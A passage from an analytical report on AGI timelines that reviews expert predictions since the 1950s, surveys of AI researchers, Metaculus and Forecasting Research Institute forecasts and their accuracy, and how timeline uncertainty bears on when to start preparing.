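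## How experts and forecasters have answered, and how well

Test scores don't show how much AGI still requires, so every timeline depends partly on someone's judgement. AI researchers have been publishing forecasts since the 1950s. Some of the dates they predicted have passed, and thousands of researchers have answered the same questions in successive surveys, so we can check how reliable these judgements are.

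### Dated predictions since the 1950s

The best-known study of such predictions, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), concluded that experts added nothing and that anyone using a timeline should make it much wider, but parts of the study were wrong. It used 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common, and seven dates were later than 2100. Predictions most often put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. This was true of 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%). The fifteen predictions that had already failed clustered in much the same way.

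Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. People judge well when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, and AGI forecasters have neither advantage. Armstrong and Sotala also thought that experts could estimate how long hard work would take, but not how long an insight would take. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open so long that they thought it unlikely to be solved soon, and Claude and Levent Alpöge's reported proof came fourteen years later.

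Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three other well-known figures were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by each person's field.

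| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers, but the groups clearly differ. AI Impacts, where Grace works, also removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date among predictions made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AGI researchers may know something that their colleagues don't. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests another explanation, that the people most optimistic about a field may be the ones who enter it.

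The argument from failed predictions was also flawed, because only short predictions have had time to fail. Suppose that in 1990 equal numbers of people had predicted AGI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2012, the ten- and twenty-year predictions would have failed. Those would average fifteen years, while the full set would average twenty. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* instead compared statements made before and after 2000, and found that the predicted time to human-level AI was about the same in both groups.

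Forecasters can keep predicting that AI is twenty years away, as in the old joke, without making a mistake. One who believes that AGI has a steady 3% chance of arriving each year will put her median 23 years ahead every time someone asks. A constant distance is suspicious only if researchers learned things along the way that should have changed it.

Early researchers were also less uniformly optimistic than people remember. Six public statements from before 1980 put AI less than thirty years away, but when Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, their median estimate was fifty years. Fifty years have now passed, and people still disagree about whether AGI exists.

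### Four surveys of AI researchers

Surveys are probably a better guide to what a field believes than public predictions, because people who volunteer a prediction often have something exciting to say. AI Impacts found that surveys produced dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people. An early survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), reported a median estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

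AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. Its main question is when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a higher bar than AGI because it includes physical tasks such as wiring a house. AI Impacts also asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions are about what will be feasible, not what employers will adopt.

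*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 waves and compares them with 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives the results of the newest wave. The table shows the dates by which the combined forecast reaches 50%. Its last column is the wait for all occupations divided by the wait for all tasks.

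| Survey taken | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation | Ratio of waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 2.7 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 3.7 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 3.9 |
| December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 4.1 |

Almost all the change in the forecasts came between the second survey, in 2022, and the third, in 2023. ChatGPT appeared between them, and the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved thirteen years earlier. The 2023 survey also recruited researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but those from the added venues gave similar answers.

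Respondents to the newest wave answered before the progress of 2025 and 2026, so 2042 may not reflect what researchers believe today. Only about 10% of those invited replied. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its sample from.

In a smaller, more recent poll, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers in October 2026 about AGI, meaning a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% said such a system already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. Yet 52% said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental discovery. These percentages imply that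 at least 19 of the 103 thought both that a fundamental discovery is missing and that AGI is here or no more than five years away. The poll is too small to establish how common that combination is, but it shows that some researchers don't treat a missing discovery as a reason to expect a long wait.

### What the wording changes

The 2023 medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations came from the same survey. Grace and colleagues asked one random group of respondents about tasks and another about occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

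The two groups also differ below the median. The group asked about tasks gave a 10% chance by 2027, four years after the survey, while the group asked about occupations gave a 10% chance by 2037, fourteen years after it. The second wait is 3.5 times as long as the first, close to the ratio of 3.9 at the median, as if the wording had stretched the whole distribution almost fourfold.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations got different answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering, people asked about occupations considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate has a specific obstacle in mind, while someone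 asked about "every task" may think of a typical task.

A separate experiment changed only the form of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 10%, 50% or 90% chance that machines could do every task. The others gave the chance of this happening within 10, 20 or 50 years. The median was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second.

Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if researchers had held settled beliefs about the date, both groups should have given roughly the same answers. A gap this large suggests that many of them had no timeline before taking the survey and formed one from whatever the question brought to mind.

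The answers are still somewhat informative. In 2023 and again in 2024, both dates moved earlier, so the direction of change depends less on the wording than the date itself does. But a fourfold error is serious when choosing between long and short timelines. On the illustrative curves used earlier, the medians of "5 to 50 years" and "100 to 1,000 years" differ by a factor of twenty, and a factor of four is nearly half of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

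People also misstate the definitions when they cite these results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. But it describes the 2023 question about tasks as asking when machines could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is Müller and Bostrom's definition and is much easier to meet.

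### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, using a more precise definition of AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

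In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100, and their median date was 2047.

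These dates assume that the panel agrees before 2100. To remove that assumption, we multiply each probability by the 80% chance that it does. The experts then give AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with a median in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. They imply about a two in three chance of AGI within fifty years, well below the 90% implied by "5 to 50 years", and leave at most 20% for AGI arriving after 2100 or never.

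The question also depends on people agreeing that a system meets the standard, and they might not agree until years after it is built. Half the panel might dispute whether a system met the standard, much as people now dispute claims about GPT-6 Astra. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises other questions put to this panel for asking what its members will say instead of what will happen. A contributor to the discussion adds that the panel's baseline scenario for AI progress may already be more ambitious than members would have forecast unprompted.

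### Metaculus and the forecasters who changed their minds

Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time, so the site's record shows how opinion moves between surveys. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that in 2021 users expected the first general AI in 2049, in 2022 they expected it in 2037, and in 2023 they expected it in 2033. In his essay for Forethought, Ord says that over five years the median forecast fell from about fifty years away to about five, which put it around 2030 by early 2025.

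The date has since moved the other way. On 26 July 2026, the site's list of questions gave a forecast of October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. To count, a system must pass for human in a two-hour conversation and assemble a model car, among other tests, so the forecast partly depends on robotics. On the same day, the forecast for a question about "weakly general AI", which has easier tests, was August 2028.

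Individual forecasters have also revised their estimates in both directions. In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Cotra gave a median of 13 years until AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, Kokotajlo gave 4 and Erdil gave 40. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's forecast has since moved later and Erdil's earlier. By 2025, Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work was 2045. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, to which Kokotajlo belongs, revised its dates to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

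In the dialogue, Erdil gave a 50% chance that models based on growing computing power captured most of what mattered. If he were sure they did, he said, he would roughly agree with Cotra. If they did not, he saw no other clear path to AGI. He did not think he could simply adopt a "more uncertain" distribution in that case, because any distribution needs a typical time scale. He chose a long one, which he thought suited a technology that people believe is possible but have no concrete plan to build.

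His argument explains how an unknown gap in the science can lead to a late median forecast for AGI without certainty that AGI is far away. It also depends on the time scale he chose, which the lack of a plan doesn't determine.

### Answers of a century or more

Few prominent AI researchers have put AGI more than a century away. The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the best-known exception. For his 2018 book *Architects of Intelligence*, Martin Ford asked leading researchers by what year there would be a 50% chance that AGI exists. Brooks said 2200, and Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029. The eighteen answers averaged 2099.

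Brooks argues that people misjudge AI because they reason about it as they would about another person. Someone who can describe a photograph can usually say what might happen next, so observers assume that a machine with the first skill has the second. He also thinks people underestimate how long new technology takes to deploy. In January 2018, he predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He has reviewed his list of dated predictions every January since.

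He was still sceptical in September 2025, when he argued that today's humanoid robots would not learn to use their hands as people do. But much of his evidence concerns robots, and AI could match people at virtually any cognitive task without physical dexterity. Deployment also matters less for forecasting AGI, which arrives when a system has the ability, even if most firms take decades to use it.

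The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar date by a different method. From 2012, he asked AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the previous twenty years. About a dozen answered, typically saying 5% to 10%, and hardly any had noticed progress speeding up. At that pace, the remaining 90% to 95% would take another 180 to 380 years, so Hanson estimated two to four centuries.

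Hanson's method has the advantage of asking researchers about a past they had seen instead of asking them to predict the future. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo said he had considered the method and found it weaker than computing-based models, though he still gave it some weight.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues used a similar method on a much larger scale. They asked researchers what fraction of the way to human level their area had come since they began working in it, and projected that rate forward. The median projection was only 19 years. A researcher with ten years' experience would get the same result by estimating that their area had come about a third of the way in that time.

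Both projections assume a constant speed, so the difference comes from the respondents' answers. Hanson's first respondents were looking back over the two decades before deep learning took off, while many of those in 2023 had seen little except deep learning. In the same survey, 60% said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their career, and 17% said the first half. A forecaster who uses Hanson's method today therefore has little reason to keep his original estimate of centuries.

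But neither projection is by itself a forecast of AGI. AI might reach human level in vision, translation and planning separately and still lack an ability that no subfield studies, and the slowest subfield could take much longer than the median.

The largest group to give an answer of more than a century is the ordinary AI researchers whom AI Impacts asked about occupations. Their combined forecast was 120 years away in 2016 and 142 in 2022, then fell to 93 in 2023 and 74 in the newest wave. Colleagues who were asked about "every task" gave a date less than half as far away, so the longer forecasts aren't strong evidence that researchers had thought carefully and concluded that human-level AI was centuries away.

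### How short-range forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but many forecasts about AI in 2025 and 2026 have resolved. Superforecasters did poorly on one of the most prominent. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This one miss proves little about the forecasters' calibration, because events given a 2.3% chance should happen about once in every 43 forecasts.

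Broader reviews suggest that it was part of a pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most, and that AI experts' forecasts were better but still too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen months. Todd's own forecasts were also too slow, though readers had accused him of repeating company hype.

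The Forecasting Research Institute's results agree. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that benchmark results were outpacing most of the panel's near-term forecasts. In spring 2026, experts predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart before the survey had closed. The Institute gives that model's 80% horizon as 3.1 hours, less than the four hours or so mentioned earlier. By May, AI had therefore nearly reached the experts' December forecast if the Institute's figure is right, or already passed it if the earlier one is.

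Other groups of forecasters made different mistakes. *2025 in AI predictions* found that notable public predictions about 2025 had mostly overestimated progress. Its author notes that people who publish striking near-term predictions are likely to be those who expect a lot of progress. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports on a survey of forecasters whose median date for human-level AI was 2030. Their combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

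Different groups erred in different directions, but representative panels mostly underestimated progress. This is a reason to move their AGI dates somewhat earlier. How much earlier depends on whether that progress leads to AGI.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that short-range accuracy can't show whose timeline for human-level AI is right. It compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well, and the small advantage for people with longer timelines could easily be chance. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because they expect different things to follow from those scores. If both groups give a result the same probability, that result isn't evidence for either timeline.

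### Forecasts decades ahead

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock measured how accurate the predictions of 284 specialists in politics and economics were over long periods. He found that many did little better than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one.

Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored probabilities that people had given in 1988 and 1997 for events in the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting which borders would change, even in the short term. Forecasts about borders also lost accuracy faster as the time horizon grew.

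These results are evidence that people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. But Tetlock and his colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, so a forecaster could do well by expecting most countries to stay as they were. The researchers could also score forecasts for many countries on the same question. An AGI forecaster is estimating when one unprecedented change will happen, and the assumption that things will stay as they are is itself in dispute.

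To test the later decades of an AGI timeline properly, we would need full probability distributions, published decades in advance, for the arrival of many inventions that depended on unknown discoveries. Hardly any such forecasts exist. The AI forecasts that have resolved test knowledge of the field over a year or two, and Tetlock's forecasts test judgement about slow political change over 25 years.

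### Whether large revisions are a bad sign

The median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved by sixteen years between 2021 and 2023. A large revision does not by itself make a forecast worthless, because a forecaster who never revised would be ignoring the evidence. But she should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she gives AGI a 30% chance by 2040 and expects to say 40% next year, she already has reason to say 40% now.

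This rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed date, not to the median, which tends to drift later as years pass without AGI. If the current US presidential term ended without AGI, for example, Kokotajlo's median would move from 2030 to about the start of 2033 even if he learned nothing else. A consistent forecaster should expect small moves towards later dates, but a move towards an earlier date needs some news to explain it.

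The AI Impacts median moved earlier three times in a row. If either direction were equally likely each time, this would happen one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence of bias. Similar moves in other forecasts in 2022 and 2023 add little evidence, because everyone was reacting to the same language models. The Metaculus dates also did not keep getting earlier after early 2025.

The revisions also look larger in years than in probability. In 2022, researchers gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance by 2047. A year later they put the chance by 2047 at 50%. Their odds for that date had risen from about 1:2 to 1:1, which would be the right response to evidence twice as likely if such AI arrives by 2047 as if it doesn't. Researchers could reasonably have treated ChatGPT as evidence of that strength. The median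 of a distribution this wide can move by thirteen years even if the original forecast was not badly calibrated.

Other answers in the same survey are harder to defend. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, in both 2022 and 2023. On average, the predicted dates moved only one year earlier, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later, but the predicted date for automating all occupations moved 48 years earlier. Researchers may have concluded that general ability would follow more quickly from specific skills than they had thought. Or their answers to the general questions, which already varied so much with the wording, may have reflected the mood that year.

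Surveying the same people again removes one source of noise from comparisons over time. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 panelists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how much AI would have changed society by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. Both increases were modest, given that benchmark scores exceeded the panel's expectations during that period.

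The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) devised a test of whether forecasters' revisions are too large. For an event with probability p, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%. If a forecaster updates correctly, her squared revisions should add up, on average over many questions, to the fall in her uncertainty. Suppose she puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 20%, and in the following years at 40%, 60% and 50%. Her squared revisions total 0.09, while her uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.25. On one question this could be bad luck, but a forecaster whose squared revisions repeatedly exceeded the fall in her uncertainty would be overreacting to news. AGI is a single question, so forecasts of AGI alone can't show that someone overreacts, but researchers could apply the test to the hundreds of AI milestones that Metaculus users have forecast over the same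 years.

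## What each answer implies for action now

Forecasts of "5 to 50 years" and "100 to 1,000 years" both span a factor of ten, but only the first leaves people unsure what to do. A student choosing a career or a government reforming its schools would plan differently if AGI were five years away than if it were fifty. Hardly anyone would change their plans if AGI were 1,000 years away instead of 100.

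Discounting leads to the same conclusion. Economists usually value a benefit less the later it comes. At 3% a year, $100 is worth $86 today if it arrives in five years, $23 in fifty, $5 in a hundred, and almost nothing in a thousand. Delaying it from 5 years to 50 lowers its present value by $63, while delaying it from 100 years to 1,000 lowers it by only $5. People who refuse to discount human lives can still leave preparing for a distant AGI to later generations, who will know more and will have time to do it.

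### Fifteen years of preparation

Suppose preparing for AGI takes 15 years because it requires training researchers or negotiating a treaty. Suppose also that AGI is certain to arrive within the stated range, and that a forecaster spreads her probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each doubling of the wait. For the forecast "5 to 50 years", the chance that AGI arrives within t years is log₁₀(t/5).

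If preparation starts today, it will be too late if AGI arrives within 15 years, which has a probability of log₁₀(3), or 48%. If it starts in ten years, it will be too late if AGI arrives within 25 years of today. The probability of that is 70%, so the delay adds 22 percentage points to the risk. Under "100 to 1,000 years", both probabilities are zero, and she could wait 85 years without any risk of being late. The bell curves used earlier give almost the same results.

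The cost of a ten-year delay depends on how long the preparation takes.

| Preparation takes | Too late even if it starts now | Added by a ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0% | 48% |
| 15 years | 48% | 22% |
| 25 years | 70% | 15% |
| 40 years | 90% | 10% |

Delay harms quick projects most, because they would otherwise have finished in time, while the slowest would probably have been too late anyway.

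Few people are certain of either range. If someone gives "5 to 50 years" a 10% chance and "100 to 1,000 years" a 90% chance, waiting ten years still raises her chance of being unready by 2.2 percentage points, all from the nearer range. The simple priors described earlier gave "5 to 50 years" a chance of between 4% and 52%, so 10% is not alarmist.

Waiting is right if it saves more than the added chance of being unready multiplied by the loss from being unready. If she puts 10% on the nearer range, the added chance is 2.2 points, so she should wait only if the loss is less than about 45 times what waiting saves. The ratio is 4.5 if she puts 100% on that range and 450 if she puts 1% on it. At 10%, a government that would save $1 billion by waiting should start now if being unready would cost more than $45 billion, which is less than the American economy produces in a day. A company deciding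 whether to redesign its software might lose only ten times what it would save, so it should wait at 10% but not at 100%.

These ratios hold only if preparation is certain to prevent the loss. If it has only a one in ten chance of doing so, the ratio at 10% rises from 45 to 450, and waiting looks much better.

### The case for waiting

Waiting can prevent a lot of wasted work when nobody yet knows what to prepare for. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then discover that the danger lay in another part of AI, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord called this problem nearsightedness and thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

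If early work is worth that little, a $1 billion programme started later could achieve as much as a $10 billion programme started now. A 10% credence in the nearer range would justify starting now only if being unready would cost more than about $400 billion.

Ord excepted several kinds of work from this advice. Correcting a mistaken strategy and gaining skills that people will use for decades both do more good the sooner they happen. An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in sequence, so extra people at the end cannot make up for a late start. He recommended building flexible resources first, such as money, influence and trained people, and leaving most specialised research until later.

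When he wrote this, he relied on a survey that put human-level AI about 25 to 35 years away. His current median is 2038, which is 12 years away, so there is less time to wait for better information before starting specialised research. The advice also assumes that people will recognise when "later" has come.

### Why no signal may come

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that AGI will have no equivalent of a fire alarm. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Five of eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

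Yudkowsky argues that people look to others to see whether a situation is an emergency, while trying to appear calm themselves. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but it works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky expected that people would be able to explain away each sign of AGI. Nobody knows how much intelligence an impressive task requires until a machine does it, so the first tasks machines master will tend to be ones that require less than people thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about AI but also that chess was easier than they had thought. Yudkowsky considered the victory of DeepMind's AlphaGo at the game of Go a more serious sign, because its methods were more general. He still couldn't say whether it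 meant that AGI was ten years away.

He also doubted that experts would warn that AGI was near. Many said they would believe this once they could see how to build AGI, once their own work stopped feeling difficult, or once a system seemed intelligent in conversation. He thought those conditions would hold only when AGI was almost finished or already existed. The difficulty of today's work is a poor guide because tools improve so quickly that, by his estimate, one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years earlier.

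At one conference, he asked a panel of prominent researchers, who had agreed that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered hesitantly. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named scoring 80% or 90% on a test of common-sense reading, when the best result was 50% to 60%. Within a few months, another system reached about 70%.

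The essay argues that "we will start when it is clearly close" is a plan only if someone has written down what will count as close and what people will do then. It cites the surprises of the Wright brothers and Fermi, but it does not argue that AGI is near.

Some of his predictions have proved more accurate than others. He thought that even blatant signs might only just make it acceptable to say that AGI was ten years away. But Ord's essay for Forethought recounts that in January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. People can now say such things without embarrassment, but they still disagree about what the signs mean, as the arguments over GPT-6 Astra show.

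A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them to, so researchers could choose a milestone in advance and practise responding to it. Anthropic's warning line, described earlier, is such a milestone, and people already disagree about whether its models have crossed it. Even an undisputed signal could come too late, for example if it gave five years' warning for a project that takes fifteen.

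### Ord's advice for broad timelines

In "Broad Timelines", a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people should plan for the whole range of timelines, which for him is 3 to 100 years, instead of taking sides between short and long ones. Informed people disagree so much, he says, that anyone with a narrow range must think it very unlikely that any of their equally qualified colleagues see things more clearly.

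He warns officials against misusing this uncertainty in two ways. One is to pick whichever date they like because experts consider it credible. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a volcano near town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as normal because experts also find it credible that it won't. The other is to wait until experts agree. They probably won't agree until AGI is arriving, and by then only crude measures will be left. Both mistakes resemble the "safe uncertainty fallacy" described earlier.

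Ord wants governments, universities and charities to hedge by preparing for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared if AI arrives early. He thinks people who already work on AI safety may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date.

People who plan only for human-level AI arriving soon risk relying on conditions that will have changed by the time it arrives. By 2035, other companies might lead AI development, China might make its own advanced chips, and mass unemployment might have transformed public opinion. Ord therefore advises against giving up principles to please the companies and politicians now in power. In the interview published by Wiblin, he similarly argues that starting a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away, but could be the most important thing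 to do if it were ten years away.

He also thinks the people who worry most about AI undervalue slow work, such as founding a research field or training students. For example, he estimates that a book takes about five years to have much influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. His median forecast is about twelve years, so a project that takes that long to have an effect keeps about half its value. It is still a better choice than a quick project if it would otherwise do more than twice as much good.

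*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of the same interview, gives a higher range of losses for five-year projects, 20% to 50%. Ord argues that a loss of this size matters little if a slow project would otherwise achieve ten or a hundred times as much. He thinks people who can act now should keep doing so, and people with a rare chance to build an institution should take it. He doesn't think every individual should hedge, as long as someone is preparing for each plausible date.

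### Whether early arrival deserves extra effort

The argument for working on unlikely early scenarios is older than the current boom. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that. He assumed that every doubling of the work on a problem of unknown difficulty raises the chance of solving it by the same amount. One more year of work then adds ten times as much to a total of 100 years as to a total of 1,000. Because people would have less time to work on an early AI, each contribution would count for more. His formula is

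value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = (p₁/p₂) × (n₁/n₂) × (r₂/r₁)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total work people would eventually do on it. The subscripts 1 and 2 mean early and late. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median estimates of 0.22, 1.5 and 10 for the three ratios. Those estimates make work on early AI about 3.3 times as valuable as work on late AI, even though they thought early AI much less likely.

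The ratio ranges from 0.12, using the lowest estimates, to 153, using the highest. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done now attracts more work later, which made the late scenario about one and a half times as valuable. He thought the truth lay somewhere between the models and leaned only weakly towards more work on early AI.

The same formula applies to the two ranges. Someone who gives "5 to 50 years" a 10% chance and "100 to 1,000 years" a 90% chance should aim direct work at the nearer range if people would do more than nine times as much work in the longer one. This assumes that today's work is equally relevant to both. People very probably would do that much more work over several centuries.

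*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a study from the Center on Long-Term Risk, similarly concludes that funders should probably be spending more now. Money saved for later can also be lost. One funder the study mentions, the FTX Foundation, stopped paying grants when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022.

One reply to Ord's essay used the same kind of argument to conclude that most people should focus on short timelines. Its author gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. The author thought early scenarios were more dangerous and easier to plan for, and that work aimed at them would usually still be useful if AGI came late. Another reader doubted this last point, arguing that AI companies justify pushing the technology forward by saying AGI may come soon anyway, and that pushing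 it forward does harm if AGI would otherwise have come late.

Delaney adds in *What timelines to act on* that switching from a short plan to a long one is easier than the reverse, although nobody can build a community quickly at the end. He suggests acting as if AGI will arrive at about the 30th percentile of one's timeline. In the example above, that means planning for ten years under "5 to 50 years" and two hundred under "100 to 1,000 years". He calls the rule very simplistic, since ideally people would weigh the effects of their actions for every possible arrival date.

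He also shows how the choice depends on how dangerous people think AGI is. Someone who expects it to go well in most cases may think disasters happen mainly when it arrives unusually early, so she should work on scenarios where it arrives early. Someone who expects disaster by default may think humanity has a chance only if AGI arrives late, so she should work on those scenarios.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. They compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. Taylor estimated that a future without a takeover would be 29% more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and MacAskill estimated 54%. The main drawback of the 2027 case was a higher risk that a few people would seize power,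 while in the 2045 case it was greater influence for authoritarian governments.

If the 2027 and 2035 cases are equally likely and a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case, she should focus on the 2027 case only if she could cut the risk by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. Taylor and MacAskill think experienced researchers probably can, but that funders should aim nearer to 2035 because new organisations need time to use large sums well. For work on making the future better in other ways, they favour dates more than ten years away. They admit they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The extra 30% to 50% needed to favour 2027 is also small compared with the disagreement about how likely each date is.

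### Projects that take decades

Unlike people who focus on early arrival, Benson-Tilsen wanted more people to work on things that would help in twenty or fifty years. This was partly because he thought AGI was unlikely to come within five years, and partly because, as he wrote in his 2023 essay, if it did come that soon, nobody would have learned to control it and everyone would die.

He also argued that funders can neglect slow projects even if their shared timeline is correct. Suppose ten funders agree that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and a 40% chance of arriving later. Each looks for the single best project and chooses one that pays off within ten years. Slow projects get nothing, although there is a 40% chance that AGI arrives late enough for them to help. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of effort, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, and the two kinds of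 project are otherwise equal, six funders should support fast projects and four slow ones.

To avoid this mistake, each funder has to ask what the others already fund. Benson-Tilsen thought the neglect was also self-perpetuating, because researchers don't propose slow projects that they expect nobody to fund, so funders see no good ones. His own preferred slow project was raising human intelligence, so that people could solve AI safety problems that are too hard for them now. If solving those problems requires smarter people, he argued, raising human intelligence a year sooner would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year.

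His case for long projects is weaker if AI can be made safe in the near term, or if AI progress since 2023 has shortened the time available. The argument about funders still holds in both cases, because it applies to any timeline with a substantial chance that human-level AI arrives late.

### Planning without a single distribution

Someone who believes nobody can know the date still has to choose a plan. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed robust decision making around 2000 for choosing plans under this kind of uncertainty. Planners simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, look for the conditions in which it fails, revise it and repeat. They prefer a plan that does reasonably well across those futures to one that is best in the most likely future. Water agencies in the western United States have used the method to plan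 for an uncertain climate.

A common way to compare plans is by their regret, which is how far a plan's result in a given future falls short of the best result possible in that future. The table gives invented scores for the net benefits of four plans.

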